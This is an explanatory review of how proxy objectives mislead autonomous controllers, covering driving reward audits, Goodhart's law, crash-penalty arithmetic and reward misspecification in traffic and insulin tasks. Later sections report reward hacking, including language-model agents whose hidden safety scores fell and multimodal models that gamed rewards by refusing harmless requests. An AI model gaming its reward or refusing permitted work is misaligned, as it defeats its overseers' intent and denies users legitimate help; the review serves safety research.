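# Proxy objectives and unintended behaviour in safety-critical autonomous control

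## What a controller is told to optimise, and how that can differ from what is wanted

A controller is the software that chooses a machine's actions from moment to moment. Controllers drive driverless taxis, tell pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft come too close, and set the doses insulin pumps deliver. Engineers call such control safety-critical because an error can kill. Designers cannot specify the right action for every situation in advance, so they choose an objective, a quantity that ranks possible behaviours, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. The objective usually stands in for something the designers care about but cannot measure directly, and when the two differ, the machine can behave in ways they did not intend.

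Take a car that carries a passenger ten kilometres to a pharmacy. Ten times a second, say, the controller receives the positions and speeds of everything nearby and picks a steering angle and an acceleration. The rule that maps each situation to an action is the policy. Engineers may write it by hand, or a learning algorithm may find it by trial and error, usually in a simulator. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, a reward function gives a number for every step of behaviour: a little for each metre of progress, a deduction for a harsh stop, a large deduction for a collision. The objective is the average, over all the trips the car might make, of the rewards added up along the trip:

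J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here π is the policy, r₁ to r_T are the rewards at each step, and E is the average over chance events such as what other drivers do. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) points out that engineers who work on planning and control tend to write a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed.

A designer can also impose a constraint, a condition that actions must satisfy even when breaking it would score better on the objective. Enough progress can make up for the reward lost by speeding, but not for breaking a speed limit set as a constraint.

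### Why designers use proxies

Knox and colleagues list many criteria for a good drive: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, cyclists, residents, regulators and the manufacturer all have a stake in the trip, and the weight each deserves varies from place to place. Much of the trip's value comes only at the end, so a learning algorithm gets little feedback before then.

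Crashes, the outcome that matters most, are rare. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025) cites a human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in the harder traffic of San Francisco. At the national rate, a 10 km trip to the pharmacy would end in a crash about once in 80,000 attempts. Comparing two competent policies by counting crashes would take an enormous number of trips, so designers instead count more frequent events, such as hard braking, small gaps to the vehicle ahead or drift from the centre of the lane. An objective of this kind, which designers use because they can measure or optimise it, is called a proxy objective.

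Even a simple proxy, such as measuring progress by the share of the route that the car covers, can be hard to get right. A policy that always stops halfway scores one half on average, and so does a policy that completes half its trips and declines the rest. Knox and colleagues remark that they would much rather have the second policy for their own commutes. The score is also the same whether the passenger is going to the pharmacy for urgent medicine or for a snack.

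Economists encountered the problem of optimising a proxy long before roboticists did. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces it to Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that monetary measures became unreliable after central banks adopted them as targets. The popular wording of Goodhart's law is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

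Taken literally, Goodhart's law is too strong. The goal can be written as G = M + ξ, where M is the measure and ξ is the gap between them. Selecting the policies with the highest M keeps some that serve the goal well and others whose M overstates how well they serve it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap, meaning how often extreme values of ξ occur. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. They distinguish a weak form, in which increasing M further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. In the notation of *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the strong form holds when the average of G among cases with M above some level m falls as m rises.

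Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward in small artificial decision problems, such as finding a way across a grid. They drew a true reward at random, made proxies by mixing in varying amounts of a second random reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That rate does not carry over to cars, whose designers do not pick rewards at random, but it does show that an imperfect proxy can often be optimised without such a fall.

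### When driving beats parking

The choice between moving and staying put shows most plainly how an objective turns into caution or recklessness. Score a completed trip 1, staying parked 0 and a crash −C. If the probability of a crash is p, a drive is worth on average

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−C) = 1 − p(1 + C)

and this is more than 0 only if p < 1/(1 + C). With C = 9 the controller accepts a crash risk of up to 10%. With C = 999,999 it accepts one in a million. Knox and colleagues use the same comparison, which comes from utility theory, to work out how much risk a reward function tolerates.

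Under the larger penalty, a learner that still crashes in 1% of its trips scores better by parking than by driving. Each drive is worth 1 − 0.01 × 1,000,000, or −9,999, on average, while parking is worth 0. The learner therefore stays parked and never gets the practice that would lower its crash rate. Staying parked is right for so poor a driver on a public road, but it needlessly prevents learning in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives tolerably well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its proper value.

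The right crash penalty, C, depends on the harm. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. If a passenger values the trip at about that much, a C of roughly a million suits a crash that is certain to kill one person, but it is too large for one that only dents a bumper. If a designer applied it to every police-reported crash, the average American driver, who has one crash in 80,000 such trips, would score higher by never driving.

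A controller is excessively cautious when it gives up more progress or usefulness than the reduction in risk is worth to the people affected. In the extreme case, paralysis, it stops or refuses to act although a reasonable action exists. Three different mistakes in the inequality can cause excessive caution.

A controller's objective can differ from what is wanted when a penalty is set too high for the harm it represents. Setting the reward for progress too low has the same effect, because only the ratio between the two matters. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) describes a reward with weighted penalties for driving close to obstacles, departing from the desired speed, and changing lanes or accelerating needlessly. When the weight on the speed penalty is small, the resulting policy drives very slowly or sets the speed to zero.

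A car may also stay put when it should go because its risk estimate is too high. The controller cannot observe p directly, so it uses an estimate. With C = 9, a true risk of 2% and an estimate of 15%, the car wrongly stays put. The cause may be a sensor that registers steam as a solid object, or a prediction that every pedestrian will step off the kerb. On the road, such errors produce false alarms, which are warnings, braking or evasive manoeuvres when there is no real danger. A controller can also learn to overestimate risk during training. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that a vehicle acting at random hits road edges far more often than it reaches its goal. The learning algorithm can then underestimate future reward and undervalue actions such as accelerating, so the vehicle freezes on the road. Their remedy is enough random exploration early in training for the vehicle to reach some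 goals. An alternative is to remove crashed vehicles without deducting any reward, since a removed vehicle already misses the reward for arriving.

The remaining mistake is to leave the harm of stopping out of the objective. Zero is a fair score for a car in its own driveway. But a controller that cannot continue normally still has to do something, and designers give it a default safe response for the purpose: stop, pull over, or ask a remote worker for help. A stop in a live traffic lane or across the exit of a fire station is worth less than zero. If stopping costs S, going on is better whenever 1 − p(1 + C) > −S, which gives

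p < (1 + S)/(1 + C)

With C = 9 and S = 1, the acceptable risk rises from 10% to 20%. A controller whose objective omits S will stop whenever the risk is between 10% and 20%, even though it would do better to keep moving.

Engineers need to know which mistake they are dealing with, because the wrong repair can be dangerous. If a car's sensors report obstacles that aren't there, reducing C will get the car moving, but it will also make the car less likely to stop for real obstacles.

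The opposite of each mistake makes the controller reckless. The penalty or the estimate of risk may be too low, or the objective may leave out harm the car does to people outside it. With C = 1, the controller drives at any crash risk below 50%, and most of the published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could check scored crashing halfway through a trip higher than staying parked. OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for safety research, with the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, the car earns more by driving recklessly.

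OpenAI's answer was constrained reinforcement learning, which means maximising the return within preset safety limits, as defined in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey). The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the penalty for collisions until the car meets it. *CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to lane keeping, for which earlier work had combined several aims using fixed weights. An acceptable collision rate is easier to discuss in public than an abstract penalty C. However, it limits only an average, so it is looser than a constraint on every action. Paralysis also remains possible. If the learner can meet the limit in no other way, it will park, because a parked car satisfies any limit on the crashes it causes by driving.

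### Four legal signals

Designers can also draw on the law, which already attaches consequences to driving. An objective can include four kinds of legal signal, which measure different things.

Traffic rules govern how a vehicle is driven, whether or not anyone is harmed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) deducts reward when a simulated car crosses the line at a red light. The simulator in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) immediately stops a vehicle that runs a red light, collides or leaves the road. Assigning a single number to lawfulness in general is harder. Knox and colleagues note that fines, hours lost in court and time in prison have different units with no obvious conversion between them, and that someone would have to encode each region's driving laws and penalties.

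Legal fault is the share of responsibility for a crash that traffic law assigns to a party, so a reward based on it gives no signal until a crash happens. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) includes such a reward, which gives a large penalty after a collision to the vehicle that had to yield. The vehicle with priority receives no such penalty, although its occupants may be hurt just as badly.

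Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. It may fall on the car's operator or its manufacturer, and it can arrive years after the event. A manufacturer that set C by its expected payouts would weigh crashes by their cost to the company, which may be more or less than the harm to the victims.

Regulators add measures and sanctions of their own. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to report every collision and their miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues observe that a safety driver who takes over less readily improves miles per disengagement but may increase collisions. A regulator can also suspend a company's permit after one bad crash, which idles its whole fleet.

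Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits an autonomous car that had the green. The autonomous car broke no rule and was not at fault, and its maker probably owes nothing, but California still requires a collision report. If the autonomous car itself runs a red light on an empty street at night, it has broken a rule, but the other three signals (fault, liability and collision reports) may not show it.

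### Whether the objective is to blame

A car can drive badly even when its objective is sound, because it may have missed a cyclist or the learning algorithm may have failed to find the policy that scores best. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats specifying an objective and optimising it as separate problems. Knox and colleagues offer a test that uses the objective to score both the trip the car made and the same trip with the bad part corrected by the smallest possible change. If the bad version scores higher, the objective encourages the behaviour, which is then specification gaming, meaning that it does well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. If the corrected version scores higher, the fault probably lies in perception or learning.

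Sisask and colleagues found a mix of causes within one system. They trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The policies received the exact positions of other road users, so faulty detection of traffic could not explain their behaviour. The researchers then watched 110 red-light violations by one policy. In about 16% of them, the car swung into the oncoming lane to get round the end of the stop line, which spanned only the lane entering the junction. This is specification gaming by the test above, since the detour avoids the penalty.

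The paper attributes the other 84%, which the totals do not distinguish from the rest, to a mismatch between the training rule and CARLA's. Those cars had crossed the line before the light turned red, which carried no penalty in training, but CARLA counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

The reward had no term for stopping at stop signs, because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop lines from the far more common yield lines. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations that the authors watched, there was nobody to give way to, and in 14% the car failed to stop and created danger.

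The policies also stopped in the middle of tight turns that they had room to complete. Completing a turn would have scored higher than standing still, because the reward function rewarded reaching the next waypoint and moving at 2.5 m/s or more, although an observer might blame an excessive collision penalty. The authors suspect that the turns were unlike any in the training map, which would make this a failure of learning. The policies also hit light poles a few times because the authors had left the poles out of the data that the policies received.

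## Driving research rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Knox and colleagues audited the reward functions in 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on training driving policies by reinforcement learning. They included all 13 such papers they found from leading robotics or machine-learning venues and added six from respected venues that focus on autonomous driving. They say they chose ten of the 19 arbitrarily for close study, and they wrote to the authors for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward function, time-step length, conditions for ending a trip and discount factor, which sets how much less a learner values rewards further in the future.

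The audit first appeared in 2021 and was published in a journal in 2023. It covers academic research, not the objectives of commercial driverless cars. Its authors developed eight sanity checks, most of which a designer can apply before training.

| Check | A driving example that fails it |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. |
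| Preferences that differ from people's | A trip that ends in a crash scores higher than leaving the car parked. |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | Driving scores higher than parking even for a car that crashes every few kilometres. |
| Learnable loophole | The car drives in circles to collect the reward for progress again and again. |
| Missing attribute | The reward omits passenger comfort, so harsh acceleration costs nothing. |
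| Redundant attributes | One penalty covers collisions and another covers repairs, so damage to the car counts twice. |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward for speed until the car drives well in one simulator, without knowing what the new value will encourage elsewhere. |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits the length of the time step, so readers cannot tell how much a second of driving earns. |

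Knox and colleagues treat redundant attributes, trial-and-error design and incomplete descriptions as warnings, and failure of any other check as a fault. In their 2021 preprint, they had also counted a missing attribute as only a warning. All ten reward functions they studied closely lacked at least one attribute on their list of what matters in a drive, though they call this judgement highly subjective.

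### Rewarding good habits

Reward shaping adds rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to help to the reward for the outcomes that matter. Designers are tempted to use it because a learner early in training rarely earns the reward for reaching its destination, whereas a small reward for staying near the centre of the lane gives it feedback at every step.

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and thought two more arguably did. Some designers rewarded cars for overtaking or keeping their distance from other vehicles. Others penalised them for changing lanes, steering anywhere but straight ahead, or having the turn signal on.

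A good driver sometimes has to do what these designers penalised. If the shaping reward is large enough, the highest-scoring policy is no longer the best driver. The designer may not notice, because shaping often speeds up learning even when it limits how well the car can eventually drive.

Some shaping methods guarantee policy invariance, meaning the best policies are the same with and without the extra reward. Suppose a car earns a point for each metre it moves towards its destination, loses a point for each metre it moves away, and has its total from these points reset to zero when the trip ends, whether at the destination or in a crash. The shaping rewards add up to zero on every trip, so they guide the learner without changing which trips score best.

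Eight of the closely studied papers used shaping, and none offered such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward. Only two acknowledged the shaping. In one of these, Jaritz and colleagues trained a car in a racing game and reported that it missed the best line partly because it always steered towards the centre of the track, which their reward function encouraged.

Most of the eight papers judged their trained policies by measures other than total reward, and only three reported the total. Without it, readers could not tell whether a car crashed often because the learning algorithm had failed to maximise the reward or because it had maximised a bad one.

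### Crashing compared with parking

To compare the reward functions with human preferences, Knox and colleagues estimated the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for one that stays parked. They assume that anyone with a stake in the outcome would prefer the parked car to a certain collision. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, since collisions appear to have been impossible in the remaining paper's task. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car a higher total reward.

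The reward function that CARLA's developers used in 2017 is an extreme example of one that scores a crash above staying parked. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the car earns one point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecks it, the same amount it earns for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a one-kilometre trip, a parked car scores 0, a car that crashes halfway after swerving fully into another lane scores about 501, and a car that arrives scores 1,003.

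A reward function that Chen and colleagues used in 2019 deducts 10 points for a collision. The car earns 5 points for every tenth of a second at 5 m/s (18 km/h), the speed that scores best, so driving at that speed for about a fifth of a second makes up for a crash.

Other reward functions rank a crash above staying parked because they penalise standing still so heavily. In a 2020 reward function by Wang and colleagues, the car loses reward for every second that its speed is below a target. A car that stands still for the whole six minutes allowed for a one-kilometre trip scores about −3,700, while the crash scores 175.

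Completing the trip scored higher than crashing under all nine reward functions, so these scores don't mean that the trained cars learned to crash. The learner had a reason to avoid collisions because a crash lost it the reward for the rest of the trip. That deterrent weakens as the car nears its destination and less reward remains. One of the seven reward functions was for the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards.

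The estimates rest on assumptions, such as a one-kilometre route where a paper gave too little information about length. They also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Including it would probably not make the rewards favour staying parked, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a later crash. With a typical discount of 1% per step and ten steps a second, a crash 30 seconds ahead carries only about 5% of its full weight when the learner decides whether to set off.

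### The indifference point

Scoring a crash below parking is only a minimum, because the penalty may still be far too small. Knox and colleagues measured how much risk a reward function tolerates by finding its indifference point, the probability of success at which driving and parking score the same. Let p be the probability of completing the trip (in the drive-or-park inequality earlier, p was the probability of a crash), and let G be the total reward for a trip. The indifference point is the p that satisfies

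G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every trip that ends in a crash halfway. The distance it covers per crash is therefore

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose the trip is 1 km long, success scores 1, parking 0 and a crash −9. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and parking score equally on average when p − 9(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.9. At that rate the car completes nine trips for each collision, and if it crashes halfway through the tenth on average, it covers 9.5 km per collision. Under this reward function, driving beats parking for any car that covers more than 9.5 km between collisions.

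If success scores 1 and parking scores 0, driving and parking have equal expected reward when the crash penalty is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. On a 1 km trip, a designer would need a penalty of about 800,000 to make the car park unless it could match the American average of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km.

The seven reward functions that score a crash above parking have no indifference point, meaning a distance per collision at which driving and parking score equally, because driving scores higher however often the car crashes. The other two have very low indifference points. In one of these, Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross intersections with a restricted view, deducting 10 for a collision and giving 1 for getting across. Under that reward, driving and parking score equally when the car crashes once every 0.11 km.

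Cai and colleagues built LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, with a crash penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed. It breaks even at 1.02 km per collision. (The appendix to the audit gives the LeTS-Drive crash a score of −515.71, which does not fit this result. The reward formula itself gives about −2,342, which does.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American drives per police-reported collision by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37 to account for alcohol. By their estimate, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager before staying parked would earn it a higher LeTS-Drive reward. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the teenager's. The comparison is rough because a simulator may count bumps that nobody would report to the police, but these are unlikely to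 explain a factor of 2,000.

### The defence of low penalties

Researchers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low, because a realistic penalty can keep an unskilled agent parked, as in the drive-or-park example. Knox and colleagues accept this but object that the size of penalty that keeps an agent parked depends on how well it currently drives.

Under the drive-or-park inequality, a car that crashes on 10% of its trips scores higher by driving than by parking only if the crash penalty is below 9. The limit rises to 99 at a crash rate of 1% and to 999 at 0.1%. A penalty low enough to get the car driving early in training is therefore much too low once the car has improved.

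Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually. This need not change the true objective, which keeps a tolerance for risk that would be acceptable on a real road, because the lower penalty is only temporary shaping. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the shaping no longer affects which policy scores best. They proposed this without demonstrating it, and they list as future work showing that a car can learn from a reward function that passes their checks.

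All eight audited teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written the reward as a weighted sum, trained a car, watched how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This tuning probably catches blatant loopholes, which may be why the audit found none. But it fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, which gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in comparisons with others.

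Knox and colleagues approve of tuning a separate shaping reward, and of changing the true reward when the designer learns something about what people want by observing a car's behaviour. To avoid arbitrary weights, they suggest putting a monetary value on everything that matters in a drive, so that the parts can be added up. They knew of nobody who had trained a driving policy on such an objective.

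Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe trial and error in designing rewards for a car on a simulated highway. An early version rewarded the car for every second it drove at a positive speed. The car learned to avoid collisions but became "too conservative". The researchers then rewarded high speed instead, but the reward was at first so large that the car only accelerated and soon crashed.

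After the researchers reduced that reward, the car learned to change lanes to avoid crashing, but it kept switching between empty lanes. They added a reward for staying in the right-hand lane, and the driving became reasonable. In the final version, the car loses 1 point for a collision and earns 0.5 for each step in which it accelerates or drives at top speed, so two such steps offset the penalty for a crash. Each change fixed a fault the researchers had observed, but none based the collision penalty on an acceptable level of risk.

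### Rewards since the audit

More recent designs try to make cars safer without making them overly cautious. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) begins with a hazard from Knox and colleagues' work, in which a car is stuck behind an obstacle that never moves. If the reward function deducts points for waiting, the car may eventually score better by driving into the obstacle. Chen's 2019 reward function has this flaw. It deducts 10 points for a collision and one point per second, so waiting for more than ten seconds loses more points than the collision penalty.

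In their own reward function, Abouelazm and colleagues deduct nothing when the car runs out of time, since it may have good reason to wait at a junction. They also penalise risk before any collision happens. The car loses reward for coming closer to another vehicle than a fixed clearance, and for following so closely that it could not stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as possible. They adapt the second calculation from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules. The penalty for a collision is twice as large at the highest speed as at the lowest, so braking reduces the penalty even when the car cannot avoid the crash.

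In CARLA tests at junctions without traffic lights, the share of trips that ended in a collision was 21 percentage points lower with this design than with the same reward function without the risk terms. That figure is an average over three traffic densities.

| Outcome (% of trips) | Lightest traffic, without risk terms | Lightest traffic, with risk terms | Heaviest traffic, without risk terms | Heaviest traffic, with risk terms |
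|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 64.0 | 73.1 | 36.3 | 48.4 |
| Collision | 35.5 | 19.6 | 62.7 | 38.8 |
| Left the road | 0.2 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| Ran out of time | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Timeouts did not rise, so the extra caution did not leave the car stuck. But in the heaviest traffic, trips that ended off the road increased by about half as much as collisions fell, which the authors describe as a necessary trade-off. The car also still crashed in about a fifth or more of its trips. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that a car with this design may still learn never to move if progress has the lowest weight in the sum.

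Shaping is still widespread. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers that used CARLA. Going by its tables, 72 of them include a reward term for collisions, and 38 include one for drifting from the lane centre or the planned path. Knox and colleagues would generally class the second kind of term as shaping. The tables do not give the penalty sizes, so they cannot show how many of these reward functions score a crash above staying parked.

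In eleven of the surveyed papers, the trip ends if the car stays still for too long, for example more than 30 to 60 seconds. This discourages staying parked only if the car would have earned reward by continuing. If it loses reward every second, ending the trip early leaves it better off unless the designer adds a penalty. Toromanoff and colleagues, whose 2020 reward function was among the ten audited, added one. The car lost a point and the trip ended if the car stood still when it was neither behind an obstacle nor at a red light.

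Another approach is to train a single policy on many sets of penalty weights. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, every simulated car receives random weights for collisions, comfort and other terms at the start of each episode. The policy takes these weights as input and learns to drive cautiously under some and aggressively under others. Designers must still choose the degree of caution, but they can do so after training. Knox and colleagues had already noted that many of their checks apply to this kind of choice.

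Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, penalise unnecessary stops. Their car, driving in the SUMO traffic simulator, loses 10 points if it stops without a reason, runs a red light or fails to yield at a pedestrian crossing. It gains 2 points for a correct stop and loses 50 for a collision.

The researchers had trouble getting the car to stop when it should. They first penalised it for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light or a crossing, but it then stopped too early. When they shortened the distance, the car learned to escape the penalty entirely and break the rules. They do not explain how, but the car chose a new speed only once a second, so at 10 m/s it covered 10 metres between decisions and may have spent very little time in the penalty zone.

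Braoui and colleagues replaced the distances with an imaginary vehicle that appears at the stop line whenever the light turns yellow or red or a pedestrian is crossing. The car then approaches the line and stops as it would behind a stationary car. Neither of their two driving policies, one fast and one comfortable, had a collision in 25 test runs, but 25 runs are too few to rule out a collision rate of 10%. They report no comparison with a version that lacks the penalty for unnecessary stops, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

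That penalty also brings back the preference for crashing over staying parked that Knox and colleagues criticised. If the car loses 10 points at every one-second step, as the formula implies, an unnecessary six-second stop takes away more points than the collision penalty. A car that stayed parked would soon score far below one that drove well and then crashed.

Nobody appears to have repeated the audit on newer reward functions, so the share that would fail it today is unknown. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by three of the researchers behind the risk-aware design, found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards except the eight checks. The researchers consider the checks hard to apply, because nobody can work out by hand whether a reward function encourages undesired behaviour in a task as complex as driving. They suggest software that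 generates dangerous traffic situations as a possible first step towards an automatic test. Their objection is fair for loopholes, but comparing a crash with a parked car takes only a few lines of arithmetic once a paper has published its full reward function.

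## Traffic and insulin controllers trained on slightly wrong rewards

A reward function that ranks a crash below staying parked can still contain a subtler error that does harm only once a learner becomes good at maximising the reward. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied such errors in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). For each task, they wrote a true reward, representing what the designer wants, and one or more proxies that differed slightly from it. They trained policies on a proxy alone, then scored them on both the proxy and the true reward.

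"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" tests nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: highway traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and an Atari video game. The policies were small neural networks by today's standards, so how they failed matters more than the exact sizes at which they did.

In the traffic task, cars merge from an on-ramp onto a busy highway. A standard model of human driving controls most of them, and the learned policy sets the acceleration of the others. The true reward favours a short average commute, while the proxy favours a high average speed across all the cars. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a version in which the two rewards are otherwise identical, with the same terms and weights for acceleration and for the gap to the vehicle ahead.

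In the insulin task, a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes eats meals, and the policy reads the patient's glucose level and sets the insulin dose. Pan and colleagues rewarded the policy for keeping a measure of health risk low, but their true reward was based on the expected cost to the patient. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead based the true reward on health risk and the proxy on the cost of insulin. A policy can then score well on the proxy by saving on insulin while the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range.

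The "true" reward in these experiments is only the formula that the researchers withhold from the learner. A real patient cares about both health and cost, and neither reward formula establishes the right way to weigh them.

### Why a car stops on the ramp

A traffic controller trained to maximise average speed can make commute times worse. Pan and colleagues found that smaller networks let the controlled car merge, whereas larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues reproduced the behaviour. The car stands still indefinitely and blocks everyone behind it, so nobody merges and traffic on the highway flows freely.

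An example with invented numbers shows why this earns a higher reward. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and five on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 25 slow to 15 m/s, so the average speed is 15 m/s. If the car at the front of the ramp stops, the highway cars keep going at 25 m/s and the five ramp cars stand still. The average is then (20 × 25 + 5 × 0)/25 = 20 m/s, a third higher, although the ramp cars never get onto the highway.

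This trade does not work when the measure is commute time, because travel time is distance divided by speed. It grows without limit as a car's speed approaches zero, and no gain on the highway can make up for that. A stopped car counts as zero in the average speed, however long it has waited.

The car stays stopped on the ramp because stopping scores best on a measure of efficiency. The error is in how the objective counts the harm of stopping. An engineer who mistook the behaviour for excessive caution would look for a crash penalty to reduce, but the reward terms that Liu and colleagues list do not include one.

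### What greater capability did

Pan and colleagues varied the capability of their policies in four ways.

| What they varied | How | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Larger policy networks, in all four settings | With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell |
| Action resolution | In traffic, rounding the chosen acceleration more finely or more coarsely | With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about level and the true reward fell |
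| Observation quality | In the pandemic, testing a larger share of the population for infection | With more testing, the proxy reward rose slightly and the true reward fell slightly |
| Training time | In the Atari game, more training steps | Both rewards rose at first, then the true reward fell |

Finer control and better information, which normally improve a car or an insulin pump, can make it worse when the reward is wrong, because they help it reach behaviour that a less capable policy would never have found. With four of the nine proxies, however, larger networks did not reduce the true reward. This fits the finding of Karwowski and colleagues that optimising an imperfect proxy often does not reduce the true reward.

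Researchers have since seen similar gaps in systems built on language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested such agents in small grid worlds designed for safety research. Training reliably raised the reward the agents could observe, but their hidden safety score stalled or fell. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that handle images and text exploited lopsided rewards by refusing harmless or ambiguous requests. Refusing was the safer choice under the reward, so this behaviour is closer to ordinary excessive caution than the car on the ramp is.

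### Phase transitions

In four of the five cases where larger networks lowered the true reward, it dropped sharply at some threshold of capability, where the policy's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. On the traffic task, the policy switched from merging to stopping. The exception was the insulin proxy, where the true reward worsened without a sudden drop.

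The traffic controller may jump from merging to stopping because there is no good compromise between the two. A car that hesitates and then merges disrupts the highway and loses time on the ramp, so small steps away from merging may lower the proxy reward. The average speed improves only once the controller learns to stop the car instead of merging.

Such jumps are a problem for anyone who extrapolates from tests of a small controller to a larger one, because the proxy and the true reward can rise together in every test below the threshold. An engineer who upgrades the network, the sensors or the actuators might therefore need to repeat the safety tests even if the reward function has not changed.

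*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before training starts, when detectable reward hacking will begin. (Reward hacking is a common name for specification gaming by a learner.) The method learns to do this from reference training runs, and its predictions carried over to other model sizes, learning rates and training-prompt orders. The paper recommends it mainly for predicting when reward hacking will begin and comparing the risk of different training set-ups, not as an exact substitute for training. The experiments concern models that learn from prompts, so it is unknown whether the method would have predicted the stopped car.

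### Polynomaly

Pan and colleagues also asked whether a detector could recognise a bad policy without knowing the true reward. In their benchmark, Polynomaly, the detector receives a trusted policy of moderate performance and an unknown policy, and must judge whether the unknown one is aberrant. The test policies come from the traffic and pandemic tasks.

Their baseline detectors compare how the two policies would act in the same situations. For example, at the end of the ramp, the trusted policy might have a 90% chance of accelerating and the unknown policy a 5% chance. The detectors measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using the standard Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances, and combine the results from many situations into an anomaly score.

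The detectors were rated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so none would be safe to rely on alone.

Part of the difficulty is that distance from a trusted policy is itself a proxy for harm. A policy that drives better than the trusted one also chooses different actions, so distance alone doesn't show whether a policy is better or worse. Small differences in actions can also do great harm if they accumulate. An insulin policy makes 5,760 decisions in a run of the simulator (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*). If it gives slightly too little insulin each time, every decision stays close to the trusted policy's, but the patient's glucose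 can end up far from where the trusted policy would have kept it.

Better detectors exist, but the published results do not show that they would do better on Polynomaly. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) tested automated detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. The detectors caught 81.7% of reward hacking cases, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. The share of false alarms would be higher where reward hacking was rarer.

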